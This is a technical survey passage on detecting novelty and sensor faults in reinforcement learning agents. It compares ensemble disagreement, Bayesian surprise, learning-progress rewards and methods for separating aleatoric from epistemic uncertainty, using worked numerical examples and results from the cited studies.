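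In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues tested whether disagreement could detect unfamiliar states. Their agent learned to travel from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half. The researchers then swapped the two sides, which produced states the agent had never encountered. They used a network with ten outputs, each trained on a different part of the data to predict future reward. Throughout training, the outputs disagreed more in the swapped grid than in the original, and adding a random prior widened the gap. A single network with random parts switched off was sometimes more uncertain in the familiar grid. The test shows only that disagreement can detect novelty, because it contained no random states, which the researchers left for later work.

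Repulsive training instead pushes the models apart as they learn. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a term to each training step that moves a model away from similar ones. They show that, in theory, the ensemble then approaches the correct Bayesian distribution. According to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), designers have applied repulsion to the models' weights, internal features, sensitivity to the input, and predictions. Repelling the weights alone may not help an alarm much, since the graph networks had different weights and still made nearly the same predictions.

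All these methods need more computation and storage than a single model. Training and storing five separate models takes about five times as much of each, and running them in parallel saves time but reduces neither. For continuous control, MAX used 32 networks, and Shyam and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more computation than competing methods. Sedlmeier and colleagues reduced this overhead by having the ten outputs share their hidden layers, but those outputs may then make the same mistakes.

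Scoring can still be fast enough for many robots. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports 222 microseconds per step for Haider and colleagues' five-network detector, although a rival detector took only 1.7.

### A score that ignores the outcome

MAX can plan ahead because disagreement depends only on the current observation and the proposed action. For the same reason, it misses the changed state, like the evidential network's epistemic score. All five models predict 0, and the reading of 1 arrives after the score is computed. MAX can also miss reversed steering, because the models may all agree on the wrong turn.

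This helps to explain why the spread of the samples did worst in Haider and colleagues' comparison of four scores. Disagreement may rise later, if the odd reading becomes part of the next input or the fault takes the agent into an unfamiliar state. The delay depends on the fault, and with some faults neither happens.

The same models can supply the missing check if they also predict the noise. When the reading arrives, the detector divides the squared error by the total variance, which is the predicted noise plus the disagreement. The table assumes 100 visits each to the quiet and noisy states.

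| State | Disagreement, before the outcome | Squared error divided by total variance, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.0001 | about 1 on average |
| Noisy | 0.029 | at most 2.1 |
| Unseen | high if the models guess differently | often low if the disagreement is high |
| Changed | 0.0001 | 99 |

The detector needs both scores. In an unseen state, strong disagreement among the models inflates the total variance, which can make a large error look normal. If the models' guesses have a variance of 4 and the reading is 2 away from their average, the second score is at most 1. The first score, which measures disagreement, would catch that state. The second would catch the fault, and it can also catch a large error when the models all make the same wrong guess and disagreement stays low.

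Both checks miss unfamiliar places where the models still predict well. For example, a robot may be able to predict how its wheels behave on any flat floor but not know what to do in a strange room. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* identifies this gap in detectors that score transitions and tries to fill it with a separate score for how familiar the state and action are. Adding that score brought no discernible benefit, but the tests mostly injected faults into the sensors, actions and dynamics and did not place the agent somewhere new.

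## Bayesian surprise and learning progress

Bayesian surprise and learning progress measure how much a model learned from an observation, whereas disagreement among models estimates beforehand how much it could learn. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves the model's beliefs, and learning progress measures how far the model's errors fall as it trains. If an agent has already rolled a die a thousand times, another roll should score close to zero even though the agent could not predict the face, because it learns almost nothing from the result.

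### How far an observation moves a belief

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer that has several hypotheses M about the world and gives each a probability P(M). These probabilities are the prior. When data D arrive, Bayes' rule turns them into the posterior:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) P(M) / P(D).

The surprise is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

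surprise = Σ P(M | D) log [P(M | D) / P(M)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If the data leave every probability unchanged, each logarithm is zero and so is the surprise. In the journal version, Itti and Baldi (2009) stress that the rarity of an observation makes no difference unless the observation also changes beliefs.

"Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention" includes an example similar to the noisy TV. A shower of randomly coloured pixels keeps exciting detectors of colour and motion, but it soon stops being surprising because the observer has nothing more to learn from it. The paper also reports the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. About 72% of the movements went to places with above-average surprise scores, and the score predicted gaze better than the five other measures tested, including one based on outliers. This is good evidence about what attracts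 attention, though people also look at many things that pose no danger.

A coin shows how the score behaves. Suppose that an agent considers every probability of heads p between 0 and 1 equally likely, so that its prior density is 1 everywhere. After one head, the density is 2p, and the surprise is

∫ 2p log(2p) dp = log 2 − ½ = 0.193 nats,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the density is a narrow hump around 0.5, and another head barely moves it.

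| Observation | Surprisal (nats) | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first flip | 0.69 | 0.193 |
| Heads after 10 balanced flips | 0.69 | 0.040 |
| Heads after 100 balanced flips | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Heads after 1,000 balanced flips | 0.69 | 0.0005 |
| Tails after 100 heads in a row | 4.62 | 0.418 |

Surprisal stays at 0.69 in the first four rows because the agent always gives heads a probability of one half. Bayesian surprise falls roughly as 1/(2N), where N is the number of flips. It can rise again, as in the last row, where a tail from a coin that had always landed heads moves the agent's belief more than the first flip did.

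Visit counts can stand in for this decay. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use a bonus that shrinks as visits increase, citing an earlier result that information gain is at most the inverse of a form of visit count. They had also tried disagreement among networks that predict future reward, but its value was near 10⁻⁷, too small to guide the agent.

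Bayesian surprise is closely related to the ensemble scores. Its average over the outcomes the agent considers possible is the mutual information between the outcome and the model. The surprise of the actual outcome can be much larger or smaller than that average.

### Beliefs about a network's weights

Exact posteriors are easy to compute for a coin but intractable for a network with thousands of weights. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates them with a Bayesian neural network that stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. After each transition, the method computes how training on that transition alone would change these means and standard deviations. The intrinsic reward is the KL divergence between the new and old distributions over the weights.

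Finding the best new belief for every transition would take too long, so Houthooft and colleagues take a single step towards it. For the means of the weights, this gives

surprise ≈ ½ λ² Σ sᵢ² gᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the belief about weight i, gᵢ is how strongly the new observation pulls on that weight, and λ is the size of the step. The standard deviations contribute a similar sum. A weight therefore adds to the surprise only if the observation pulls on it and the network is still unsure of its value. A familiar die keeps pulling on the weights, but they have become so certain that the score stays low.

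In the simplest case, the model has one weight per state, which stands for the average reading there. After n visits, the belief about that average has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the noise. A reading y pulls on it with a force of (y − m)/σ², where m is the current estimate. With λ = 1, the surprise is

(y − m)² / (2nσ²).

This is half the squared standardised residual, divided by the number of visits. Bayesian surprise thus divides the error by the expected noise, as a variance-predicting network does, and then shrinks the result as the state is visited more often.

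Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks that gave a reward only at the goal. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached it, and adding a reward for prediction error did not help much. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. None of these tasks contained a noisy TV, so the results are better evidence that VIME helps agents explore than that it resists noise.

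A small demonstration in the appendix is more relevant to an alarm. Houthooft and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on a simple curve and, just before the 10,000th training step, introduced data from outside the original range. The KL divergence rose sharply, then fell as the network learned the new data. The rise is useful for an alarm, but the fall would be dangerous if the new data came from a fault. VIME also divides each score by the typical score of recent episodes. An alarm should not do this, because it would magnify tiny belief changes once the agent knew its surroundings well.

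### Surprise without a weight update

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2021) avoids the weight update by measuring the change in beliefs about a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarises each transition. One network uses the current state and action to predict a distribution over these numbers, which serves as the prior. A second network also receives the next state and outputs the posterior. A third reconstructs the next state from the latent variable. The score is the KL divergence between posterior and prior, and computing it takes only one pass through the first two networks.

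The latent score takes less computation than VIME's, but it depends on what the agent has learned about one transition rather than about the world in general. If the latent variable records which face a die shows, the posterior picks out one of six faces on every roll, and the score averages at least log 6, or 1.79 nats, however familiar the die is. The score can fall below this only if the latent variable stops recording the face. Training encourages this by penalising the divergence between posterior and prior, but whether it happens depends on the weight of that penalty.

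Latent surprise coped well with noise in a variant of the handwritten-digit test. Mazzaglia and colleagues measured the ratio of the reward for the random pairs to the reward for the predictable ones. It settled near 1 for latent surprise and ensemble disagreement, but stayed higher for RND and inverse-dynamics features. A ratio of 1 means that the random pairs were no more attractive than the predictable ones. That is enough for an explorer, but an alarm would also need both rewards to be low.

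They then used MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy versions, an extra action worked as a remote control that changed a random number in the agent's observation. While the agent took this action, the car either froze or kept rolling without power. The table gives the average coverage over eight runs.

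| Method | No noise | Car freezes | Car keeps rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8% | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| VIME | 89.6% | 69.4% | 84.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 90.9% | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| RND | 67.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 91.8% | 28.8% | 17.3% |

The three methods based on information gain kept most of their coverage, and the other two lost more than half. The extra randomness was only a single number, though, which is much simpler than a screen of static.

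### From falling surprise to falling error

Learning progress measures only how the model's errors change, without using its beliefs. Houthooft and colleagues show that it is still closely related to Bayesian surprise. In a later version of his theory, Schmidhuber rewarded an agent for finding a shorter description of its history. If the model's beliefs are exact, the reduction in length equals the KL divergence used in Bayesian surprise, with the prior and posterior swapped. Houthooft and colleagues' experiments found no significant difference between the two versions of the divergence.

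In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in error to fix a problem with his own curiosity method. Researchers in developmental robotics studied intrinsic motivation more broadly, and in 2007 Oudeyer and Kaplan published a typology of computational approaches to it. Oudeyer later worked with Lopes and others on estimating learning progress from data for agents that plan with a learned model.

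The simplest version, as Bhaskara and Wang write it, compares two errors on the same transition:

progress = error before the update − error after the update.

This formula rewards a familiar die for as long as the model keeps adjusting, although the reward should be zero. Suppose each update moves the prediction 1% of the way towards the latest reading. The error on that reading then falls by 1% whether or not the model has learned anything general. The average absolute error is 1.5 for the die and 0.08 for the quiet sensor, so the rewards are about 0.015 per roll and 0.0008 per reading. The next roll undoes most of the apparent improvement.

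Measuring the second error on a new roll avoids this bias but makes the score erratic. If the model predicts 3.5, a six followed by a three lowers the squared error from 6.25 to 0.25, which looks like great progress, but learning from the 101st roll actually lowers the expected squared error by only about 0.0003. A useful progress score therefore has to average out the random variation between rolls.

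### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues do this with a second network. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, has a dynamics model that predicts the next observation and an error model that predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is

reward = g(o, a) − log MSE,

where o is the current observation, a is the action, g is the error model's prediction and MSE is the mean squared error that the current dynamics model actually makes. Because g also predicts a logarithm, halving the error earns log 2, or 0.69, whether the error falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The two networks train at the same intervals. The error model learns from a fixed-length queue of recent errors, and the reward stays at zero until the queue is full.

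Once the dynamics model has learned the die, the two terms cancel on average, but individual rolls still score 1.8, −0.4 or −1.4, depending on how far the face is from 3.5.

Hou and colleagues credit the idea to a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which they say found that people naturally monitor their own learning progress while exploring. That finding supports using learning progress to judge what is worth exploring, but it doesn't show that people use it to recognise danger.

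The paper also offers a theoretical argument, and describes the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain. Monotone would normally mean that an observation with a higher information gain always earns a higher reward. The theorem proves something weaker:

- The reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant c.
- The reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and under an extra condition the reverse also holds.

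The theorem's lower limit on the reward does not guarantee that more informative observations earn higher rewards. With c = 1, an observation with an information gain of 1 could earn a reward of 5, while one with an information gain of 2 could earn a reward of 3. Both satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also describes an idealised reward, averaged over the prior and computed for a complete dataset. That reward can never be negative, whereas the practical one is negative on two thirds of die rolls. A second theorem is meant to show that the averaging is necessary. Its proof relies on a setting of the model that fits the data better than the trained one, but Hou and colleagues say they use the best-fitting setting in practice, so no better one exists. The scores of individual rolls are erratic, which is a more convincing reason to average.

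In experiments on noisy digits, the method's rewards for both predictable and random pairs reached zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for an aleatoric mapping agent. The aleatoric mapping agent also gave the two kinds of pair different rewards while it was learning, so it would have temporarily sought out one kind more than the other.

Hou and colleagues also ran a version of MountainCar in which an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the average coverage over five runs and its standard deviation.

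| Method | No noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% ± 14.5 | 28.0% ± 10.1 | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 | 85.9% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, partly because it had less coverage without noise. The ensemble explored considerably more in the noise-free setting. With noise, their coverage differed by six percentage points and the spreads overlapped, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. The comparison also left out VIME and latent Bayesian surprise. Latent Bayesian surprise covered 82.4% in a similar test by Mazzaglia and colleagues, but the two versions of the task differ too much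 for a direct comparison.

Results were similar over ten runs in a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most positions when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, they visited slightly fewer positions than agents rewarded for reaching states far from those already visited in the episode. They also visited more positions with the noisy wall than without it. Since noise shouldn't help exploration, this difference is probably due to chance variation between runs.

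The result most like an alarm comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. The intrinsic reward decayed as the agent ran out of new rooms it could reach, then jumped after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a region it had never visited. Learning progress can therefore signal unfamiliar places, at least while the model is still training.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang reward the progress that the model can still make instead of the progress it has just made. They start from the model's total improvement on every transition the agent has visited, summed over all of training. Most of the terms in this sum cancel, so the whole history doesn't have to be rechecked after each update. For a transition visited at step 3, the later improvements are e₃ − e₄, e₄ − e₅ and so on, where eₜ is the model's error on that transition at step t. If training ends at step 100,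 these add up to e₃ − e₁₀₀. The reward for each visit is therefore the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the error that is left. The reward is

reward = current error − critic's estimate of the remaining error.

The critic only has to learn how hard a state is to predict, which is easier than predicting the observation itself. In the experiment, its estimate for random states came within 5% of the correct value by step 400 of 35,000.

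The test used a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. The pictures were fixed in one half of the grid, while in the other half the pixels changed at random on each visit. All the agents trained the same world model, which predicted the picture from the cell's position, and they differed only in their reward. Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's average error on the fixed pictures over five runs. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07.

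| Reward | Final error on fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random exploration) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| RND on the picture | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

RND got stuck in the random half only when its input was the picture. By the end of training, that agent spent about 1% of its time among the fixed pictures. With the position as input, the RND agent divided its time almost equally between the two halves, showing no preference for the half where the model could learn. The Curiosity-Critic agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps among the fixed pictures.

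One-step learning progress did worse than random exploration. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the variability of single-sample errors, and the bias towards noisy states probably contributed too. The grid suits random exploration because it has no obstacles and the agent starts at the border between the halves. The comparison didn't include an ensemble, because the study covered only rewards that a single world model can supply. The results show that a learned noise estimate can improve on simpler rewards in a small grid, but not that it outperforms ensemble disagreement.

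### The two scores as alarms

The running example shows how these scores would behave when the quiet sensor jumps from 0 to 1. The table assumes 100 visits to each familiar state, and the last two columns also assume fully trained networks. Where a cell has three scores, they are for rolls of three or four, two or five, and one or six, in that order.

| State | Bayesian surprise | Learning Progress Monitoring | Curiosity-Critic |
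|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.005 on average | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Noisy | 0.0004, 0.004 or 0.011 | 1.8, −0.4 or −1.4 | −1, 0 or 1 |
| Unseen | high if the belief is still wide | depends on the error model's guess | high if the error exceeds the critic's guess |
| Changed | 0.49 | −5.9 | 0.92 |

Bayesian surprise separates the fault from the die by a wide margin, but the margin depends on how often the agent has visited each state. After 10,000 quiet visits, the model's estimate of the sensor's average is so precise that one odd reading hardly moves it, and the same fault scores only 0.005. A roll of one or six would score twice that if the agent had rolled the die only 100 times. A detector can therefore miss a fault in a state the agent has visited many times.

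Bayesian surprise has a related weakness, which Itti and Baldi consider a strength. An observation that is very improbable under every hypothesis causes little Bayesian surprise, because it doesn't help to choose between them. If two hypotheses about a coin both give it a probability of 0.001 of landing on its edge, and it does, the surprisal is 6.9 nats but the Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi consider it a false alarm when an outlier detector reacts to such an event, but in a robot the event might be the first sign of a broken part.

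A designer can reduce both problems by including the fault among the model's hypotheses. Suppose the model assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that the sensor has failed and could read anything from 0 to 10. A reading of 1 is so improbable for a working sensor that the posterior probability of failure rises to almost 100%. The surprise is then about log 100, or 4.6 nats, however many times the agent has visited the state. This works only for faults the designer has at least roughly anticipated.

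Learning Progress Monitoring gives the fault the lowest score in the table, because the error is much larger than the error model predicted and this counts as negative progress. An alarm that fires on high scores would therefore miss the fault. With the sign reversed, the fault would score 5.9 and a die roll at most 1.4. But the score would then no longer measure learning. It would compare an error with the usual error in that state, much as dividing by the predicted variance does. Curiosity-Critic has the same problem as other scores that subtract the noise, because it gives a roll of one or six a slightly higher score than the fault.

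As with a variance-predicting network, continued training would hide the fault, because the progress score returns to zero once the dynamics model has learned the faulty reading. Stopping the training prevents this but also ends the progress that the score measures. Bayesian surprise is easier to use with a fixed model. The latent version needs no update, and VIME already computes the belief change for each transition separately from its regular training, so an alarm could record the score and discard the update.

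An agent can't use either score as a warning before its first action in a new state, because Bayesian surprise requires the action's outcome and learning progress also requires the model to train on outcomes. In one test, Hou and colleagues put their agent in a grid with lava, where a wrong step is fatal. It succeeded about as often as an agent with inverse-dynamics features, but an agent that could learn about lava only from the outcome would have to step into it first.

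Some dangers also produce no learning progress. If a robot enters a room too complicated for its network to model, its errors stay high and barely fall, so the room scores as low as a familiar die. Bhaskara and Wang note that their critic treats any error the network cannot reduce as noise, which they consider an efficient use of a limited network. An explorer loses little by leaving such a room, but an alarm based on the same score would stop sounding there while the robot still could not predict the effects of its actions.

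## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Most of the detectors described so far have to tell noise from ignorance, and sceptics doubt that they can for two reasons. First, the boundary between the two moves whenever the agent gets a new sensor or a different model. For example, a room too complicated for one network may be easy for a larger one, so the larger network could learn to predict what is noise to the smaller one. Second, in trained networks, the estimates of noise and ignorance tend to rise and fall together.

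### What counts as random depends on the agent

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) describe the distinction in engineering risk analysis as depending on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) otherwise. Two engineers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

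If an agent's only sensor reports the face of a die, each roll will always have a variance of 2.92. An agent with a high-speed camera could in principle predict the face from how the die leaves the hand. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* similarly treats a coin flip as unpredictable, whatever extra information is available, except to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle. The paper contrasts the coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half, as with the coin, but a dictionary would settle the question.

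Whether an agent can reduce its prediction errors depends on its model as much as on its sensors. For example, a pseudo-random generator might multiply its last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 0, it produces 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on, passing through all 16 numbers before it repeats. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting number can predict the whole sequence. A model that can only fit a straight line from each number to the next has an average squared error of 19.7 at best, compared with a variance of 21.25 in the numbers themselves. A table with 16 entries makes no errors after one full cycle. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* classifies errors that come from the choice of model as epistemic. But an agent limited to the straight line can't reduce its error by training longer, so it has the same effect on that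 agent as noise.

Better instruments remove some of the uncertainty about the weather and leave the rest. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Without a barometer, an agent can do no better than predict rain with probability 0.5. If 1 stands for rain and 0 for a dry day, the outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now give the agent a barometer that reads low on half the days and high on the others, with rain on 90% of the low days and 10% of the high ones. For either reading, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability of rain is now always 0.4 away from 0.5, which accounts for the other 0.4² = 0.16:

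0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16.

An agent without the barometer could not remove the 0.16 however many rain records it had, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for that agent, but a designer who could install a barometer would call it epistemic. A satellite image might reduce even the 0.09.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many things. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training, and the model's present estimate of that uncertainty. These can all differ. For example, if a rain model is trained in one city and tested in another, rainfall may be more random in one city than in the other, and the model's estimate may match neither.

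### Estimates that rise and fall together

Even if everyone agreed on the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty, a network would still have to separate them in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the smaller CIFAR-10. Disentanglement means that two estimates each respond to only one kind of uncertainty. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, which the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

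On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order, so a detector could flag the same images using either one.

Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are rare in ImageNet and networks therefore have higher epistemic uncertainty about them too. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues treated disagreement between human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty and compared it with the networks' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45, well below 0.78. The check is not fully independent, because the true epistemic values are unknown and it uses the networks' own estimates instead.

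De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that correlation is the wrong test, because even perfect estimates will be correlated if noise and ignorance occur together in the data. They instead change one kind of uncertainty at a time. They vary ignorance by training networks on 1% to 100% of the data, and noise by scrambling the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples. In each experiment, they measure how closely each estimate follows the resulting change in accuracy.

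A good epistemic estimate should change with ignorance but not with noise, and a good aleatoric estimate should do the opposite. The test has to check both conditions. Total uncertainty rises with both noise and ignorance, so it would pass a test that checked only whether an estimate changes with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

The table gives the size of the correlations for an ensemble trained on ImageNet, using the entropy formula.

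| Estimate | With its own kind of uncertainty (ideal: 1) | With the other kind (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| Aleatoric | 0.999 | 0.947 |

The epistemic estimate, which matters more for an alarm, passed both parts of the test. The aleatoric estimate failed the second part because it varied with the size of the training set almost as closely as with the noise. Two other formulas applied to the same ensemble gave epistemic estimates that correlated with the noise, at 0.64 and 0.69. This fits the earlier calculation for bell curves, in which noise cancels out of the mutual information but not out of the variance of the models' means.

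Results on four smaller datasets were less encouraging. De Jong and colleagues average the four departures from the ideal into one error, where 0 is perfect. The average error ranged from 0.363 to 0.460 with the entropy formula, depending on the type of network, and from 0.507 to 0.729 with a variance-based formula. Flipout, which adds random changes to a single network's weights, had the lowest average error on these datasets, although de Jong and colleagues name ensembles as the best method overall. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) had also found that ensembles were best at separating the two kinds of uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which reviews the dispute, repeats de Jong and colleagues' conclusion that no current method fully passes.

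Starting from a pretrained network made the separation worse. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. The estimates of epistemic uncertainty were very low, probably because the copies began with the same weights and so made similar predictions. Robot builders often start from a pretrained vision network because it needs less new training data, so the same problem may affect many practical alarms. It may also explain some of the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet, where they used pretrained networks, but not those on CIFAR-10, where, according to de Jong and colleagues, the networks were trained from scratch.

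An aleatoric estimate can rise or fall as the training set grows, even when the noise in the images stays the same. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also varied the training set from 1% to 100% of two image datasets. The estimate fell in three of their four cases, but it usually rose when de Jong and colleagues trained models from scratch. De Jong and colleagues made more passes over the smaller training sets to prevent underfitting, which may account for the difference.

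Wimmer and colleagues also criticise the entropy formula. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. All of its uncertainty ought to be epistemic, but the formula assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric part and 0.28 to the epistemic part. An agent that knows the coin has either two heads or two tails gets the maximum epistemic score of 1 bit, although it knows much more than the first agent. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

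Both scores are reasonable measures of how much each agent would learn from the next flip. The second agent would learn everything about its coin, while the first would learn very little. The 0.28 bits is the Bayesian surprise of 0.193 nats for a first flip, converted to bits. However, an alarm should react more strongly to the first agent's situation, and mutual information is higher for the second's.

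Treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts also causes a problem. Before any data arrive, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If they share a scale, as they do in the entropy formula, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for a fair coin, which always has 1 bit of noise. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the total minus the epistemic part is at best a lower bound on the noise.

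### The excess over the best predictor

The conceptual objection is weaker when the boundary is drawn for a particular agent rather than for all agents. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that once the designer has chosen a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting data, the reducible part has an exact value, which is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after unlimited data. For an agent that has no barometer and already knows that it rains on half of all days, the whole 0.25 is irreducible. The policy matters because a robot that never enters a room will not learn about that room, however long it runs.

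Nobody can train on unlimited data, but another definition avoids the need to. Lahlou and colleagues (2023), as Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, summarise them, define epistemic uncertainty as a model's excess error over the best possible predictor. That predictor makes the smallest expected error that the available information allows. For squared error, it predicts the true average m, so if the model predicts f,

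excess error = E[(y − f)²] − E[(y − m)²] = (f − m)².

A model that predicts 3 for the roll of a fair die has an expected squared error of 3.17. The best prediction, 3.5, has an expected squared error of 2.92, so the model's excess error is 0.25. This excess doesn't depend on how confident the model is, and it includes mistakes that all the models in an ensemble share.

The quantity in the definition can't be measured directly because the best predictor's error is unknown. Aleatoric mapping agents and Curiosity-Critic both subtract an estimate of that error, but the estimate may be badly wrong in an unseen state.

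Schulte and colleagues look for excess error without estimating its size. They want to know whether it is worthwhile for a control engineer to train a learning agent, so they test whether an existing model's errors depend on the measurements and control inputs available beforehand. If the excess error varies from state to state, the model's errors must depend on that information.

The reverse holds only if the noise is equally strong everywhere, which it isn't in the running example. Even a perfect model makes large errors at the die and small ones at the quiet sensor. Because its errors depend on the state, the test could indicate that there is something to learn when there is nothing. The test works better for a machine whose sensors are about equally noisy in all conditions.

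### Two outcomes for the same input

The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate partly because most training data contain only one outcome for each input. Imagine two large bags of coins. Every coin in the first is fair. In the second, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, but an observer can't tell which is which before a toss. With one toss per coin, both bags give about 50% heads, and no method of training on those results could distinguish them. With two tosses per coin, the two results agree about half the time for the first bag and every time for the second.

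The same idea works for any quantity. Let y₁ and y₂ be two independent outcomes for the same input, with true average m. Their difference doesn't depend on m, so ½(y₁ − y₂)² averages to the noise. To get the excess error, multiply the model's two errors together:

(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f) = [(y₁ − m) + (m − f)] × [(y₂ − m) + (m − f)].

The noise in one outcome is unrelated to the noise in the other, so every term that contains noise averages to zero. This leaves (m − f)², the excess error. With a single outcome, the model would have to square one error, and the squared noise would not average to zero.

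In the rain example, an agent without a barometer can estimate the effect of air pressure using only rain records from pairs of towns. Suppose two neighbouring towns have the same pressure, and each gets rain independently with the probability that this pressure implies. The towns have the same weather on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of days and different weather on the other 18%. Half the average squared difference is 0.09, which is the variance due to chance. If the agent predicts 0.5 for both towns, the product of its errors is 0.25 when their weather matches and −0.25 when it differs. The average product is 0.16, which is the variance due to pressure.

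In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson and colleagues train a network on pairs of outcomes. The network predicts the first outcome, then sees it and predicts the second. Rain in one town should raise the predicted chance of rain in the other from 0.5 to 0.82, which shows that the first prediction lacked some useful information. A forecaster who had already read the barometer would learn nothing more about the second town from the weather in the first.

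Ahdritz and colleagues use repeated outcomes to check a network that outputs a distribution over probabilities, such as an even chance that the probability is 0.9 or 0.1. They call the network higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities follow that distribution across all the inputs that receive it. The guarantee holds on average over those inputs, not for each one.

Two outcomes per input are enough to split the variance but not the entropy. Suppose rain is certain on 32% of days, impossible on 32% and has a probability of 0.5 on the rest. Pairs of towns would again agree on 82% of days, and the variance would again split into 0.09 and 0.16. But the average remaining entropy would be 0.36 bits instead of 0.47, and detecting that difference would take more than two outcomes per day.

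Pairs of readings from the same state are easy to collect in a simulator, where an engineer can restore the state and run it again with fresh randomness. A real agent can repeat some events, such as rolling a die, but not others, such as breaking a particular glass, and a moving robot rarely returns to exactly the same state. Two similar states can be used instead, but if their true averages differ by d, half the squared difference between the readings overestimates the noise variance by d²/2 on average.

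Consecutive readings can serve as a pair only if they are independent. Two cameras pointed at one die always record the same face, so a method that treated their readings as a pair would find no noise and classify the die's whole variance of 2.92 as learnable.

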